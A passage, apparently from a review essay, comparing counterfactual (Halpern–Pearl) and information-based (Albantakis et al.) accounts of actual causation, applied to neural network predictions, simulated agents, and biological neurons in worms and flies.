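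Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, extend the complaint, arguing that counterfactual theories have moved further from their core idea as counterexamples accumulated, and that a different kind of theory fits people's causal judgments better. But Ackermans (2025), in *Factual Difference-Making is Equivalent to a Counterfactual Theory*, responds to another of their proposals by constructing a fully counterfactual theory that gives the same verdicts in all the scenarios they discuss. If that is right, agreement with intuition on those scenarios is no reason to give up counterfactuals.

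Halpern's main reply is that many counterexamples are underdescribed. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) goes through a series of them and finds two stories that fit each description but prompt different intuitions. When he adds variables to distinguish the stories, the definition gives the intuitive answer for each. A reader might suspect that adding the right variables could produce any verdict. Halpern raises this worry himself, asking whether a verdict could keep switching between yes and no as a model grows, and his answer relies on assumptions about normality. He also says that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that he can at most show that his is useful.

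This reply is stronger for a neural network than for the ranch vote, because we can check whether a network has a hidden neuron that computes "the last four agree", whereas nobody can inspect a vote for such a separate mechanism. Rosenberg and Glymour also accept the verdict on the gang example's structure when the parts are mechanical. If a component that is stuck on switches on a second one, and either would trigger a fault, the right repair is to replace the first.

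That verdict is less helpful to someone who wants to know which hidden neurons drove an output. It excludes a neuron as a cause even though its signal was strong enough to trigger the output by itself, only because an earlier neuron that switched it on also connected directly to the output. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, both neurons would count as causes.

### How hard causes are to find

To check whether something is a cause under the 2015 version, a computer must search for variables to hold fixed and a change to the suspected cause that then removes the outcome. It can test each combination by running the model once, but there may be a vast number of combinations. Halpern proves that the problem is NP-complete for a single variable. For a group, the computer must also show that no smaller group would do, which puts the problem in a somewhat harder class called D₁ᴾ.

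The earlier versions are generally harder to compute, because the sufficiency test adds a second search inside the first. For every alteration it tries, the computer has to check that the outcome stays the same whichever of the remaining variables are restored to their original values. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern (*The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, 2014) review the result for the 2001 version: deciding whether something is a cause is NP-complete if all variables are on-off, and belongs to a harder class, Σ₂ᴾ, if they are not. They prove that the same problem for the 2005 version is complete for D₂ᴾ, which is harder still. Bertossi notes that computing responsibility is also intractable, even for on-off features.

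Some structures make the task easier. A fault tree is an engineer's diagram of how the failures of parts combine, typically through AND and OR gates, to make a whole system fail. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) proves that a computer can check causes in such a tree quickly under the 2015 version, although the task remains NP-complete under the other two. But neural networks have negative weights, which let one neuron silence another, as A silences R, and AND and OR gates alone cannot represent that.

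For larger models, one can use an approximate search instead of an exact one. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) proposes approximate methods whose precision the user can adjust. These methods may miss causes or return groups that are larger than necessary.

### Why the bank called an applicant high risk

Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) set out to find every cause of a network's output under the 2015 version, with a guarantee that none is missing, in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*. They use on-off input features, with equations describing how the features affect one another, and the trained network turns the features into a score. Hidden neurons are not variables in this model, so they cannot be causes or be held fixed.

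In the running example, a bank's network estimates the risk that a loan applicant will default and labels anyone who scores 0.5 or more as high risk. One applicant scores 0.66.

| Feature | This applicant | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| High income | Yes | – |
| High expenses | Yes | Income |
| Negative cash flow | Yes | Income, expenses |
| Guarantor | No | – |
| Unsecured exposure | No | Cash flow, guarantor |

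Each dependent feature also has a background factor that can reverse its rule's result, since a high income, for example, doesn't always bring high expenses. Negative cash flow without a guarantor would normally mean unsecured exposure, but the background factor reverses that for this applicant, who therefore has none. The factors stay fixed in every hypothetical case, so if cash flow had not been negative, the same reversal would have given the applicant unsecured exposure.

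The obvious method is to test every combination of settings. We can change each feature, hold it at its actual value, or let its equation determine it. Five features give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, of which 211 change at least one feature. With 28 features, there are about 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations.

Strobel and colleagues avoid most of this work with a technique called branch and bound. They change a candidate cause and leave open whether to hold each of the other features fixed. Then they compute a range guaranteed to contain the score for every combination of those choices. For example, suppose a node has weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, and we know only that each input lies between 0 and 1. The total must lie between −0.5 and 2.5, so the activation lies between 0 and 2.5. Repeating the calculation layer by layer gives a range for the final score, though it may be wider than necessary.

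If the whole range is at 0.5 or above, no choice of which features to hold would change the label, and the computer can discard all those combinations at once. If the whole range is below 0.5, every choice would change the label, and the candidate is a cause. If the range straddles 0.5, the computer picks one open feature and splits the problem into two branches, holding the feature in one and letting its equation set its value in the other.

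| Feature changed | First range | After splitting | Cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.08 to 1.00 | All four branches high risk | No |
| High expenses | Exactly 0.41 | No split needed | Yes |
| Unsecured exposure | One score, high risk | No split needed | No |
| Guarantor | 0.35 to 0.83 | Both branches high risk | No |
| Negative cash flow | Straddles 0.5 | Low risk if unsecured exposure is held | Yes |

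Negative cash flow is a case of preemption, with unsecured exposure acting as the relay. Removing the negative cash flow would lead to unsecured exposure, which would keep the applicant in the high-risk group. If we remove the negative cash flow but hold unsecured exposure at its actual value, "no", the label changes.

The computer checks single features first, then pairs, and so on, skipping any group that contains a cause it has already found, so every cause it reports is minimal. No larger group qualifies here, so the applicant's high expenses and negative cash flow are each a cause, and there are no others. Together they also form the only sufficient set, but Strobel and colleagues consider the two separate causes more informative, because a sufficient set doesn't show that changing either feature could be enough to change the output.

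Another applicant has a low income, which is a cause by itself because raising it would also change the applicant's expenses and cash flow. If we treat the features as unconnected, no single feature is a cause, but three pairs of features are.

### How far the method reaches

Strobel and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated models, with a limit of 180 seconds per case. It finished every case with up to 28 variables, and the median time for 28 variables was 34.5 seconds. It ran out of time on a third of the cases with 30 variables and all of those with 34. Trying every combination worked for models with up to 20 variables but failed for those with 22 or more. The approximate search of Reyd and colleagues was the fastest method for up to 10 variables, but it never finished in time for 16 or more.

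With 10 input variables, increasing the number of hidden neurons from 96 to 8,160 barely changed the running time. The limit is the number of variables, and 28 variables is far fewer than the 784 pixels of a small greyscale image, let alone the number in a model that also treats each hidden neuron as a variable.

Of the 115 cases that the method completed, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, 13.0% had exactly one and 18.3% had none. These tests looked for causes of the network's output lying within 0.3 of its actual value, so a case had no cause if no combination of inputs would have moved the output further than that. Nearly 30% of the cases had at least 15 causes. In one set of models with 28 variables, the average was above 11,000, which is too many to use as an explanation. Reporting only one cause would also mislead, by hiding the alternatives. Limiting the search to small groups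 of variables shortens the list but can miss causes, since 40% of those that Strobel and colleagues found contained more than eight variables.

They also tried the method on real data from SNAP, the largest food-assistance programme in the United States. They trained a network to predict which households' benefit decisions would be found wrong in an expensive re-investigation. It was right 62.8% of the time, barely better than the 60.3% from always giving the more common answer. This matters little for the test, because the aim was to explain the network's predictions, whether or not they were right. Ten of the network's 20 on-off inputs follow from the others under the programme's regulations. For instance, "has an elderly or disabled member" follows from two other inputs.

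The network flagged 11 distinct household profiles for review. The method found a median of 23 causes per profile when the model included the links between inputs. When Strobel and colleagues treated all 20 inputs as independent, the median rose to 50. They then repeated the input change for each of the 1,118 causes from the independent version, this time letting the linked inputs adjust. In 167 cases, or 14.9%, the change no longer removed the flag, and they call these causes spurious. They warn that the figure is specific to this network and to their simplified version of the regulations.

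"Spurious" is a questionable word for these cases. The 2015 definition lets us hold any of the other inputs at their actual values, and treating the inputs as independent means holding all of them. So each of the 167 groups still meets the second condition, and either it is a cause or it contains a smaller one. Negative cash flow in the loan example would fail the same check, because unsecured exposure would adjust and keep the label at high risk, yet Strobel and colleagues rightly list it as a cause. The 14.9% is better read as the share of causes that would have misled someone who acted on them, because a household that changed only those circumstances would still have been flagged.

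## What changes when every alternative input is taken into account?

The Halpern–Pearl definition requires at least one permitted change that would have removed the outcome, no matter how many others would have made no difference. Albantakis and colleagues instead consider every state the inputs could have been in and weight them all equally. They then measure, in bits, how strongly an event is tied to the inputs that came before it.

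They doubt that a definition revised to fit each new counterexample will work inside a neural network, where few people have intuitions about what caused what. They therefore start from general requirements and put consistency and explanatory power ahead of matching intuition.

### Five requirements

The account compares two consecutive time steps, such as a neuron's inputs and its response to them. It has five requirements:

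1. Realization: the cause and the event both happened, and the network's rules allow the one to follow the other.
2. Composition: groups of neurons, as well as single ones, can be causes and can have causes.
3. Information: the event must make its cause more probable than it would be if we knew nothing about the event.
4. Integration: a joint event in several neurons must reveal more about its cause than its parts do separately.
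5. Exclusion: an event has at most one cause, which is the group with the highest score. If adding inputs to a group doesn't raise the score, the smaller group wins.

All five requirements come from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, where the first is called "existence". The theory analyses what could have led to a system's present state and what could follow from it. The account of actual causes adds a record of what did happen. None of the calculations involve consciousness, so one can use them without accepting the theory. But anyone who does so must defend the requirements as requirements on causes, and exclusion is the hardest to defend.

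### Cause information, worked by hand

Let x be the state of a group of inputs and y the event. Then:

cause information = log₂ [ P(x | y) / P(x) ]

P(x) is the probability of that state when all combinations of inputs are equally likely, and P(x | y) is its probability once we know the event happened. Each doubling of the probability counts as one bit.

An OR neuron with inputs A and B fires on 01, 10 and 11. A is on in two of those three cases, so learning that the neuron fired raises the probability that A was on from 1/2 to 2/3. That is a factor of 4/3, or 0.415 bits. An AND neuron fires only on 11, so learning that it fired raises the probability that both inputs were on from 1/4 to 1, a factor of 4, or 2 bits.

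The neuron M fires when at least three of its four inputs are on, which is true of five of the 16 combinations. A, B and C are all on in two of those five (1110 and 1111), so the probability that all three are on rises from 1/8 to 2/5 given that M fired. The increase is a factor of 3.2, or 1.678 bits.

| Neuron and input | Candidate | Before | After | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, 11 | A on | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.415 |
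| OR, 11 | A and B on | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.415 |
| AND, 11 | A on | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| AND, 11 | A and B on | 1/4 | 1 | 2 |
| Agreement, 11 | A on | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Agreement, 11 | A and B on | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| M, 1110 | A on | 1/2 | 4/5 | 0.678 |
| M, 1110 | A and B on | 1/4 | 3/5 | 1.263 |
| M, 1110 | A, B and C on | 1/8 | 2/5 | 1.678 |
| M, 1110 | A, B and C on, D off | 1/16 | 1/5 | 1.678 |
| M, 1110 | D off | 1/2 | 1/5 | −1.322 |

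Including D doesn't raise M's score, so A, B and C together caused M to fire. Similarly, including both inputs to the OR neuron doesn't raise the score above that of a single input, so the cause is a single input. But A and B have the same score and neither contains the other, so this rule can't decide between them. Albantakis and colleagues say that one of them was the cause, but that it is undetermined which.

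Integration matters only when the event involves several neurons. Suppose an OR neuron and an AND neuron share the inputs A and B, and only A is on, so the OR neuron fires and the AND neuron doesn't. Together, these two facts mean that exactly one input was on, so the actual input has a probability of 1/2. Taken separately, the OR neuron's firing makes it 2/3 likely that A was on, and the AND neuron's silence makes it 2/3 likely that B was off, which gives 4/9 for the combination. The joint event therefore has a cause of its own, with a strength of log₂(9/8), or 0.17 bits. If the two neurons had separate inputs, the joint event would have no cause of its own.

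The formula also works for neurons that behave partly at random. Suppose a neuron usually copies its single input, and when it fires, there is a 0.9 probability that the input was on. The strength is then 0.848 bits, compared with 1 bit for a perfect copy. If the input is on but the neuron stays silent, the silence has no cause within the network.

### Why the winner is a sufficient set

For a single neuron, the score also measures how much a group of inputs raises the probability of firing, because P(x | y) / P(x) equals P(y | x) / P(y) by Bayes' rule. M fires on 5/16 of all inputs. Holding A, B and C on makes it certain to fire, so their score is 1 divided by 5/16, or 3.2, as before. Since no probability can exceed 1, the highest score in a network without randomness always goes to groups that guarantee the event, and choosing the smaller of two overlapping groups leaves only sufficient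 sets.

In such cases, sufficiency follows from the requirements Albantakis and colleagues set, although it isn't one of them. Their theorem on threshold neurons shows that if a neuron has n equal inputs and fires when at least k are on, the cause of its firing is always a group of exactly k active inputs. If more than k are on, it is undetermined which group of k is the cause. Any group of up to k active inputs has the firing as its effect, and no other group does.

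The theorem also covers a silent neuron, with on and off swapped. The paper gives the threshold for this case as n − k, but it should be n − k + 1, because M can still fire with one input off, and two must be off to guarantee its silence.

The winning group's score is log₂ of 1/P(y), so it depends only on how rare the event is. The AND neuron's cause is stronger than the OR neuron's because an AND neuron fires on fewer inputs. The score is a poor guide to how much each input contributes to a cause. For example, the neuron with weights of 5, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 7 fires only when all three inputs are on. The joint cause therefore has a strength of 3 bits, and each input by itself scores 1 bit, whatever its weight.

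Averaging does help when variables have more than two values. Suppose seven people vote on three candidates, nobody wins if there is a tie for first place, and the first candidate wins by five votes to two, with none for the third. The first candidate wins in 589 of the 2,187 possible combinations of votes, so the strength of the cause is log₂(2187/589), or 1.893 bits. Four votes are always enough to win, so the cause is four of the five votes for the first candidate, but which four is undetermined. The two votes for the second candidate are not part of the cause, though the earlier versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition would count them as causes. If the result had been 3–2–2, the cause would have been all seven votes, including the four against the winner, because the even split of those four also mattered.

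### A small network of detectors

Albantakis and colleagues also work through a toy image classifier. It has three inputs in a row, A, B and C, and three detectors. The dot detector fires if exactly one input is on, the segment detector fires on 110 and 011, and the line detector fires on 111. The input is 001, so only the dot detector fires.

| Event | Cause | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Dot detector fires | A off, B off and C on, together | 1.415 |
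| Segment detector silent | B off | 0.415 |
| Line detector silent | A off or B off, undetermined | 0.193 |

The dot detector fires on 100, 010 and 001. C is the only input that is on in 001, but it is off in the other two patterns, so learning that the detector fired lowers the probability that C was on from 1/2 to 1/3. C is a dot only because its neighbours are off, so an explanation of an image label that lists only the bright pixels can leave out part of the cause.

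Joint events have their own causes here too. The dot detector fired while the segment detector stayed silent because B was off, which is the only input state that helps bring about both outcomes.

### Opposite verdicts on the same neuron

For a neuron with independent inputs and no hidden parts, the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition names the change sets as causes, while the account of Albantakis and colleagues picks a sufficient set. The two often give opposite answers:

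| Case | 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition | Averaging account |
|---|---|---|
| OR on 11 | The pair | One input, undetermined |
| AND on 11 | Each input separately | The pair |
| M on 1110 | A, B and C separately | A, B and C together |
| M on 1111 | Each of six pairs | One of four triples, undetermined |
| Line detector silent on 001 | A and B together | A or B, undetermined |

Albantakis and colleagues object that the Halpern–Pearl results reverse the logic of the neurons. The definition gives two separate causes for the AND neuron, which needs both inputs, and a joint cause for the OR neuron, which needs only one. The objection has some appeal, but the definition is meant for a different question, namely what would have had to change for the neuron not to fire.

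Either list can be worked out from the other. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved this for machine-learning models in general in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), building on 1980s work on diagnosing faults. They call sufficient sets "abductive explanations" and change sets "contrastive explanations".

Every sufficient set must contain at least one input from every change set. If a sufficient set and a change set had no input in common, we could alter the output by changing the inputs in the change set while those in the sufficient set kept their actual values, but those values guarantee the output. Conversely, any group that contains an input from every change set guarantees the output, because the inputs outside it don't include a whole change set and so varying them can't alter the output. The sufficient sets are therefore the groups that contain an input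 from every change set and would no longer do so if any input were removed. The same holds with sufficient sets and change sets swapped.

On 1111, M's change sets are the six pairs. A sufficient set must include at least one input from every pair, so it can leave out only one input, which gives the four triples. Conversely, a change set must include at least one input from every triple. A single input is not in the triple made up of the other three, so a change set needs two inputs.

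For a neuron with threshold k and m active inputs, each sufficient set has k inputs and each change set has m − k + 1. With 11 voters and a threshold of six, each sufficient set contains six votes for the winner. Each change set contains six votes after an 11–0 result, five after 10–1, three after 8–3 and one after 6–5. Albantakis and colleagues prefer their own answer of six votes, because winning takes six votes whatever the margin. But the change sets show how close the election was.

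The duality is also a useful check. In Halpern's ranch vote on a round-up, the first two voters said yes and the other three said no. The two sufficient sets are the first two votes, and the first vote together with the last three. The change sets are therefore the first vote alone, and the second vote together with any one of the last three. Halpern's 2015 paper named only the first vote as a cause. According to Albantakis and colleagues, his 2016 book adds the three pairs. They made a similar slip in an early draft of their own paper, which named only the first two votes and counted the result's agreement with intuition as a success. In the published version, the two sufficient sets tie at 1 bit, so the three no votes are part of one of the candidate causes of the round-up.

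Both accounts therefore include all five votes. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that an input belongs to some sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some change set. So for a neuron without hidden parts, the two accounts always include the same inputs and differ only in how they group them.

According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), finding the change sets first and using this link to derive the smallest sufficient set from them is often faster than looking for that set directly. The derivation is itself NP-hard, but modern solvers can handle it in practice.

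### Equal weights or likely ones?

Instead of giving every state equal weight, we can weight each one by how often it occurs. In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) measure the strength of a connection by cutting it. They feed the open end random values, drawn according to how often the source takes each value, and measure how much the system's overall behaviour changes. They call this "factual" influence, as opposed to the "potential" influence that a connection could have if we set its source to values that hardly ever occur.

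Albantakis and colleagues accept this for a measure of expected strength, but not for a single event. They argue that if A and B are both on and an OR neuron fires, the two inputs are equivalent causes, even if A is on far more often than B. The same neuron responding to the same input should get the same explanation, whatever larger system it is part of.

As long as every combination of inputs keeps some probability, the choice of weights does not change which groups of inputs count as the cause, because only a sufficient group makes a deterministic neuron certain to fire. The weights do change the cause's strength. On 1110, the cause of M's firing has a strength of 1.678 bits under equal weighting. If D comes on one time in a hundred and we weight the states accordingly, the strength is 2.96 bits. If D never comes on and we treat it as a fixed background condition, M fires on only one of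 the eight settings of A, B and C, and the strength is 3 bits. Under equal weighting, the strength jumps from 1.678 to 3 bits when someone declares D to be background. That decision may well depend on how often D comes on, which is the kind of fact that Albantakis and colleagues wanted to exclude.

Equal weighting is also awkward for images. If every setting of every pixel is equally likely, nearly all the alternative inputs look like television static. The strength of any cause of the output "zebra" would then depend mainly on how the classifier labels static.

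Janzing and colleagues made their choice partly because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data. This isn't a problem for artificial networks, since we can run them on any input. The problem remains for living neurons, because the account of Albantakis and colleagues requires knowing the response to every combination of inputs, including those that never occur naturally.

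The two approaches also treat single inputs differently. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, a neuron fires if exactly one of its two inputs is on. If each input is on half the time, independently of the other, neither makes a difference on average, as with the agreement neuron. Janzing and colleagues still want a measure to count the influence each input has once the other is fixed, and theirs gives each connection 1 bit. Albantakis and colleagues give each input zero and assign the influence to the pair.

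These measures were designed for different purposes. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) remarks that Janzing and colleagues never meant their measure of a connection's strength to measure its contribution to the outcome. But weighting by likelihood is also possible for a single run. *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* (2018) defines the influence of one process on another at each moment of the history that actually occurred, using the processes' own probabilities. So knowing that a question concerns one event isn't enough to decide which weights to use.

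### At most one cause

If groups can be causes, then A, B and the pair AB are all candidate causes of the same event. Albantakis and colleagues defend exclusion on the grounds that accepting several of them would count the same influence more than once. After an 11–0 vote, for example, each voter belongs to 252 different groups of six. Treating every one of these groups as a cause, they argue, would multiply the voter's causal power beyond necessity.

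This is a good reason not to add up overlapping causes, but it doesn't show that only one of them is real. When both inputs to an OR neuron are on, no further fact could identify one of them as "the" cause. The answer "A or B, undetermined" comes from the rule that an output can have only one cause.

The account partly makes up for this by listing effects separately from causes. A and B each raise the probability that the OR neuron fires, so the firing counts as an effect of each, although only one of them can be its cause. A full report would therefore mention both inputs.

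But the list of effects also has oddities. For the neuron that fires if A and B are both on, or if C is on, the account correctly identifies C as the cause of firing on input 101. It also counts A as having an effect, because setting A to on raises the probability of firing from 5/8 to 3/4 when B and C could be anything. The effect disappears if we hold B off, as it actually was. Averaging over the other inputs shows what A does in this kind of neuron, but it ignores the fact that B was off, which matters for what A did this time.

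### One step at a time

The account covers only direct causes across a single time step, so it doesn't deal with preemption. Albantakis and colleagues think that some of the famous examples stop being cases of preemption once a model includes timing. If Billy's rock reaches the bottle at the same time as Suzy's, the case is ordinary overdetermination. If it arrives later, it can't have caused the bottle to break when it did.

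The relay circuit from the previous section is harder to dismiss. A makes E fire and also silences R, which would otherwise have passed on B's signal. Suppose A's signal goes through a neuron that copies it, so that it reaches E at the same time as any signal from R would. One step back from E, the copy is on and R is silent, so the copy is the cause. One more step back, A caused the copy to fire, which is the right answer. But if we jump straight from the inputs to E, the circuit behaves like an OR neuron with both inputs on, and the account doesn't single out A over B as the cause. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that longer jumps ignore what happened in between.

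Going back step by step therefore works here, but it assumes that a cause of a cause is itself a cause, which philosophers dispute.

### Tracing an agent's move

In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) used this kind of tracing to study how far simulated agents' moves came from inside, through hidden neurons, and how far the sensors drove them. Each agent moved left or right at the bottom of a small grid to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Its network had up to eight on-off neurons (two sensors, four hidden neurons and two motors). The researchers evolved 50 populations for 30,000 generations in each of three conditions: a basic task, the same task with only one sensor, and a harder task with more block sizes.

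The same move could have different causes at different times. One agent moved right at steps 15 and 32 of a trial. The inactivity of its left sensor was part of the cause only at step 32, although that sensor was connected to both motors throughout.

Among agents that had learned the task well, those with one sensor relied more on hidden neurons than those doing the basic task, presumably because they had to remember more. In agents doing the harder task, the direct causes were spread over more neurons. When Juel and colleagues traced causes back up to 15 steps, both of these groups had longer and more complex chains than the agents doing the basic task. The wiring into the motors differed little between the conditions, so a diagram of those connections would not have shown most of these differences.

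To compare sensors with hidden neurons, Juel and colleagues divided the strength of each cause equally among its members. This division isn't part of the theory, and it would give the inputs with weights of 5, 1 and 1 equal credit. They also left open whether something that causes one of an action's causes is itself a cause of the action.

Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020), in *A macro agent and its actions*, applied the method to a similar agent built from 72 logic gates. When it moved left, one motor was on and the other was off. At the level of gates, each motor's state had its own cause. The first motor's output gate, an AND gate, was on because both its inputs were on (2 bits), and the second motor's gate was off because one of its inputs was off (0.415 bits). The combination had no cause of its own, because the two gates shared no inputs. When the researchers grouped the gates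 into larger units and looked only at every fourth time step, the combination was caused by a sensor being off together with the states of two hidden units, with a strength of 0.35 bits. They take this as evidence against the view that only the smallest parts of a system cause anything. It also means that whether "moving left" had a cause depends on how one divides up the agent.

They add that in noisy systems the formula may need an extra factor to weigh a gain in probability against the number of neurons included. The choice of measure is therefore still open for neurons that respond unreliably.

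All of these networks are tiny, because an exhaustive analysis has to consider every group of inputs for every group of outputs, and every way of splitting a joint event into parts. The Center for Sleep and Consciousness' *Actual Causation* describes an online demonstration that analyses a classifier trained on measurements of iris flowers. The researchers converted the measurements into ten on-off inputs, and they also had to reduce the hidden neurons' activations to on or off, counting anything above zero as on. This discards the difference between a weak activation and a strong one, which may decide the next layer's output.

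For a single output of a deterministic network, the cause is always a sufficient set, so an investigator can skip the probabilities and use existing methods for finding sufficient sets. That search is still hard, but it is easier because it doesn't require a table of the network's response to every input. However, it doesn't give the cause's strength in bits, which requires knowing or estimating what share of all possible inputs would have produced the same output.

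## Can we tell which synapses made a living neuron fire?

The definitions in the last two sections assume that we know a neuron's equation and the state of every input. For a living neuron, researchers have to discover both by experiment. In December 2025, the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, announced a sensor that lights up when a signal arrives at a single synapse. The sensor lets researchers watch many inputs arrive, but an input can arrive just before a spike, the pulse a neuron sends when it fires, without the spike having depended on it. Watching inputs arrive therefore doesn't by itself support the claim by Dueweke (2025), the institute's communications specialist, in *Scientists develop new way to “listen in” on the brain’s hidden language*, that scientists can now identify the combinations of inputs that cause a neuron to fire.

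### Why a neuron is not a threshold unit

The neuron M had four equal inputs, and any three of them made it fire. A pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the brain's cortex, is much harder to describe. In the cortex's upper layers, such a cell typically has about 8,000 excitatory synapses, according to *Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo* (Cornejo, Bouazza-Arostegui and colleagues, 2026).

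Many synapses often fail to release transmitter when a spike reaches them. According to *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex*, about half of the spikes that reach a cortical synapse produce no response. *BRAINCELL modelling platform for stochastic nanoscale organisation and dynamic extracellular signalling* gives an average release probability of 0.36 for a neuron in the hippocampus. If spikes arrive at ten synapses and each may or may not release transmitter, there are 1,024 possible patterns of success and failure. A synapse that failed contributed nothing to the spike that followed, even though the connection exists and the sending neuron fired.

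Signals also fade on the way to the cell body. Cornejo and colleagues measured this in anaesthetised mice, using a voltage-sensitive protein in the dendrites and an electrode in the cell body. They recorded from dendritic spines, the small protrusions that carry most excitatory synapses. While the cell body was at rest, an event at a spine averaged about 23 millivolts in the spine, 15 in the dendrite beside it and only 0.6 at the cell body. When the cell body was active but below its firing threshold, the averages were 24, 19 and 15. They conclude that isolated inputs have very little effect on the cell body and that inputs arriving together have much more.

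An input with a small effect can still be necessary for a spike. If the neuron would have fallen 0.6 millivolts short of its threshold without a particular input, that input was a but-for cause of the spike.

Dendrites can also amplify their inputs. Gable, Newman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tuft Dendrite Spikes Are Accompanied by Selective Input From Distinct Functional Networks* that synapses close together on a branch are especially effective if they are active within about 10 milliseconds of each other. They can set off a dendritic spike, a surge of activity in the branch itself. Suppose inputs A and B are on one branch of a neuron, and C and D are on another. Each branch adds 1 to the neuron's total if one of its inputs is active, and 3 if both are. The neuron fires if the total is at least 3.

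| Input | First branch | Second branch | Total | Does it fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| 1010 | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| 0101 | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| 0011 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 1110 | 3 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| 1111 | 3 | 3 | 6 | Yes |

No choice of weights makes a threshold unit behave like this. If it fires for 1100 and 0011, the weights of A and B add up to at least the threshold, and so do those of C and D, so all four add up to at least twice the threshold. But if it stays silent for 1010 and 0101, the same four weights add up to less than twice the threshold.

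On 1110, A and B are but-for causes and C is not, whereas for M all three were. On 1111, the sufficient sets are AB and CD. Two active inputs are enough only if they share a branch, so the theorem on threshold neurons, which considers only the number of active inputs, doesn't apply. We need to know where each synapse is and whether its neighbours were active at the time.

Inhibitory synapses make it even harder to tell what caused a spike. *Whole-Neuron Synaptic Mapping Reveals Spatially Precise Excitatory/Inhibitory Balance* describes a map of more than 90,000 excitatory and inhibitory synapses on twelve pyramidal neurons. Synapse density varied between parts of the cell, but the ratio of excitatory to inhibitory synapses was very similar from one stretch of dendrite to the next. A spike may therefore have depended on an inhibitory synapse being inactive, just as the dot detector in the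 previous section fired partly because two of its inputs were off.

The causes of a spike would be much easier to find if only a few strong synapses mattered. *How synaptic strength, short-term plasticity, and input synchrony contribute* describes a proposal that a small fraction of strong inputs supplies most of the excitation needed for a spike. But it also cites a study of ferrets' visual cortex in which a neuron's preferred stimulus depended on the combined weight of all the synapses active together and could not be predicted from the strong ones alone.

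### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system, or a part of one, and the synapses between them. The best-studied connectome is that of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (Sar, Patton and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions, which pass electric current directly from cell to cell.

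A connectome gives most of the variables in each neuron's equation in a causal model, but not the equation itself. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, point out that the wiring often doesn't show whether a connection excites or inhibits, how strong it is or how quickly it acts. Learning and chemical modulators can also change a connection without changing the connectome. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, add that the number of synapses between two neurons doesn't translate directly into the strength of their connection.

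The worm neuron AFD, for example, excites its partner AIY by releasing a peptide, a small protein-like molecule, although it also has the machinery to inhibit AIY with the transmitter glutamate. Sar and colleagues note that there is still little direct evidence about which of the worm's synapses excite and which inhibit. Modellers commonly assume that 26 of the neurons inhibit and the rest excite.

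### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

Randi and colleagues tested how well the wiring predicts the spread of signals. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a flash of light and glow when active. The worms were awake but unable to move. Every 30 seconds, the researchers stimulated one neuron in the head and watched the others.

Measurements in 113 worms covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to count as "functionally connected" to the first. Of the other 94%, some reliably showed no response, and for others the evidence was too weak to decide.

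A large fraction of the pairs with a direct synapse reliably showed no response. Because a signal can reach a neuron by many routes, Randi and colleagues also simulated the whole network. They took the strengths of the connections from the connectome and estimated from gene activity which ones excite and which inhibit. Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to respond more strongly, but the simulation predicted the size of the responses less accurately than guessing the average for every pair would have.

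Fitting the strengths and signs to the measurements improved the match, but it remained poor as long as the simulation could use only connections in the wiring diagram. Some signals bypass synapses because neurons also release peptides and other chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to other cells, sometimes acting in less than a second. In 18 worms with a mutation that disrupts this release, predictions from the wiring diagram were somewhat better but still poor.

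Because the researchers intervened, the atlas is evidence of causation. But it mostly gives general rules, averaged over trials and animals. In most pairs, the second neuron's response varied from one stimulation to the next, and often it responded to only some of them. So we can know that one neuron can activate another without knowing whether it did so on a particular occasion.

### Predicting a fly's neurons from their wiring

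Two models of the fruit fly published in 2024 extracted much more from a connectome, but both also needed information that the wiring did not contain.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the fly's motion-detecting pathways with 45,669 neurons of 64 types. They used data on transmitters and receptors to decide which connections excite and which inhibit. That left 734 unknown numbers, such as the strength of a single synapse between two types of neuron. They set these by training the network to detect motion in videos, without any neural recordings.

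Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the network and compared the predictions of the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies. Together, the ten correctly predicted whether each of 32 types of neuron responds more to brightening or to dimming. They also identified the types known to detect the direction of motion. When the researchers kept the wiring but chose the unknown numbers at random, the network still predicted the responses to brightness well, but not the responses to direction.

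Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled nearly the whole fly brain, about 127,400 neurons, in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They added predictions of each neuron's transmitter and took the neurons' electrical properties from earlier work. They then had to choose only one number, how much a single synapse changes the receiving neuron's voltage.

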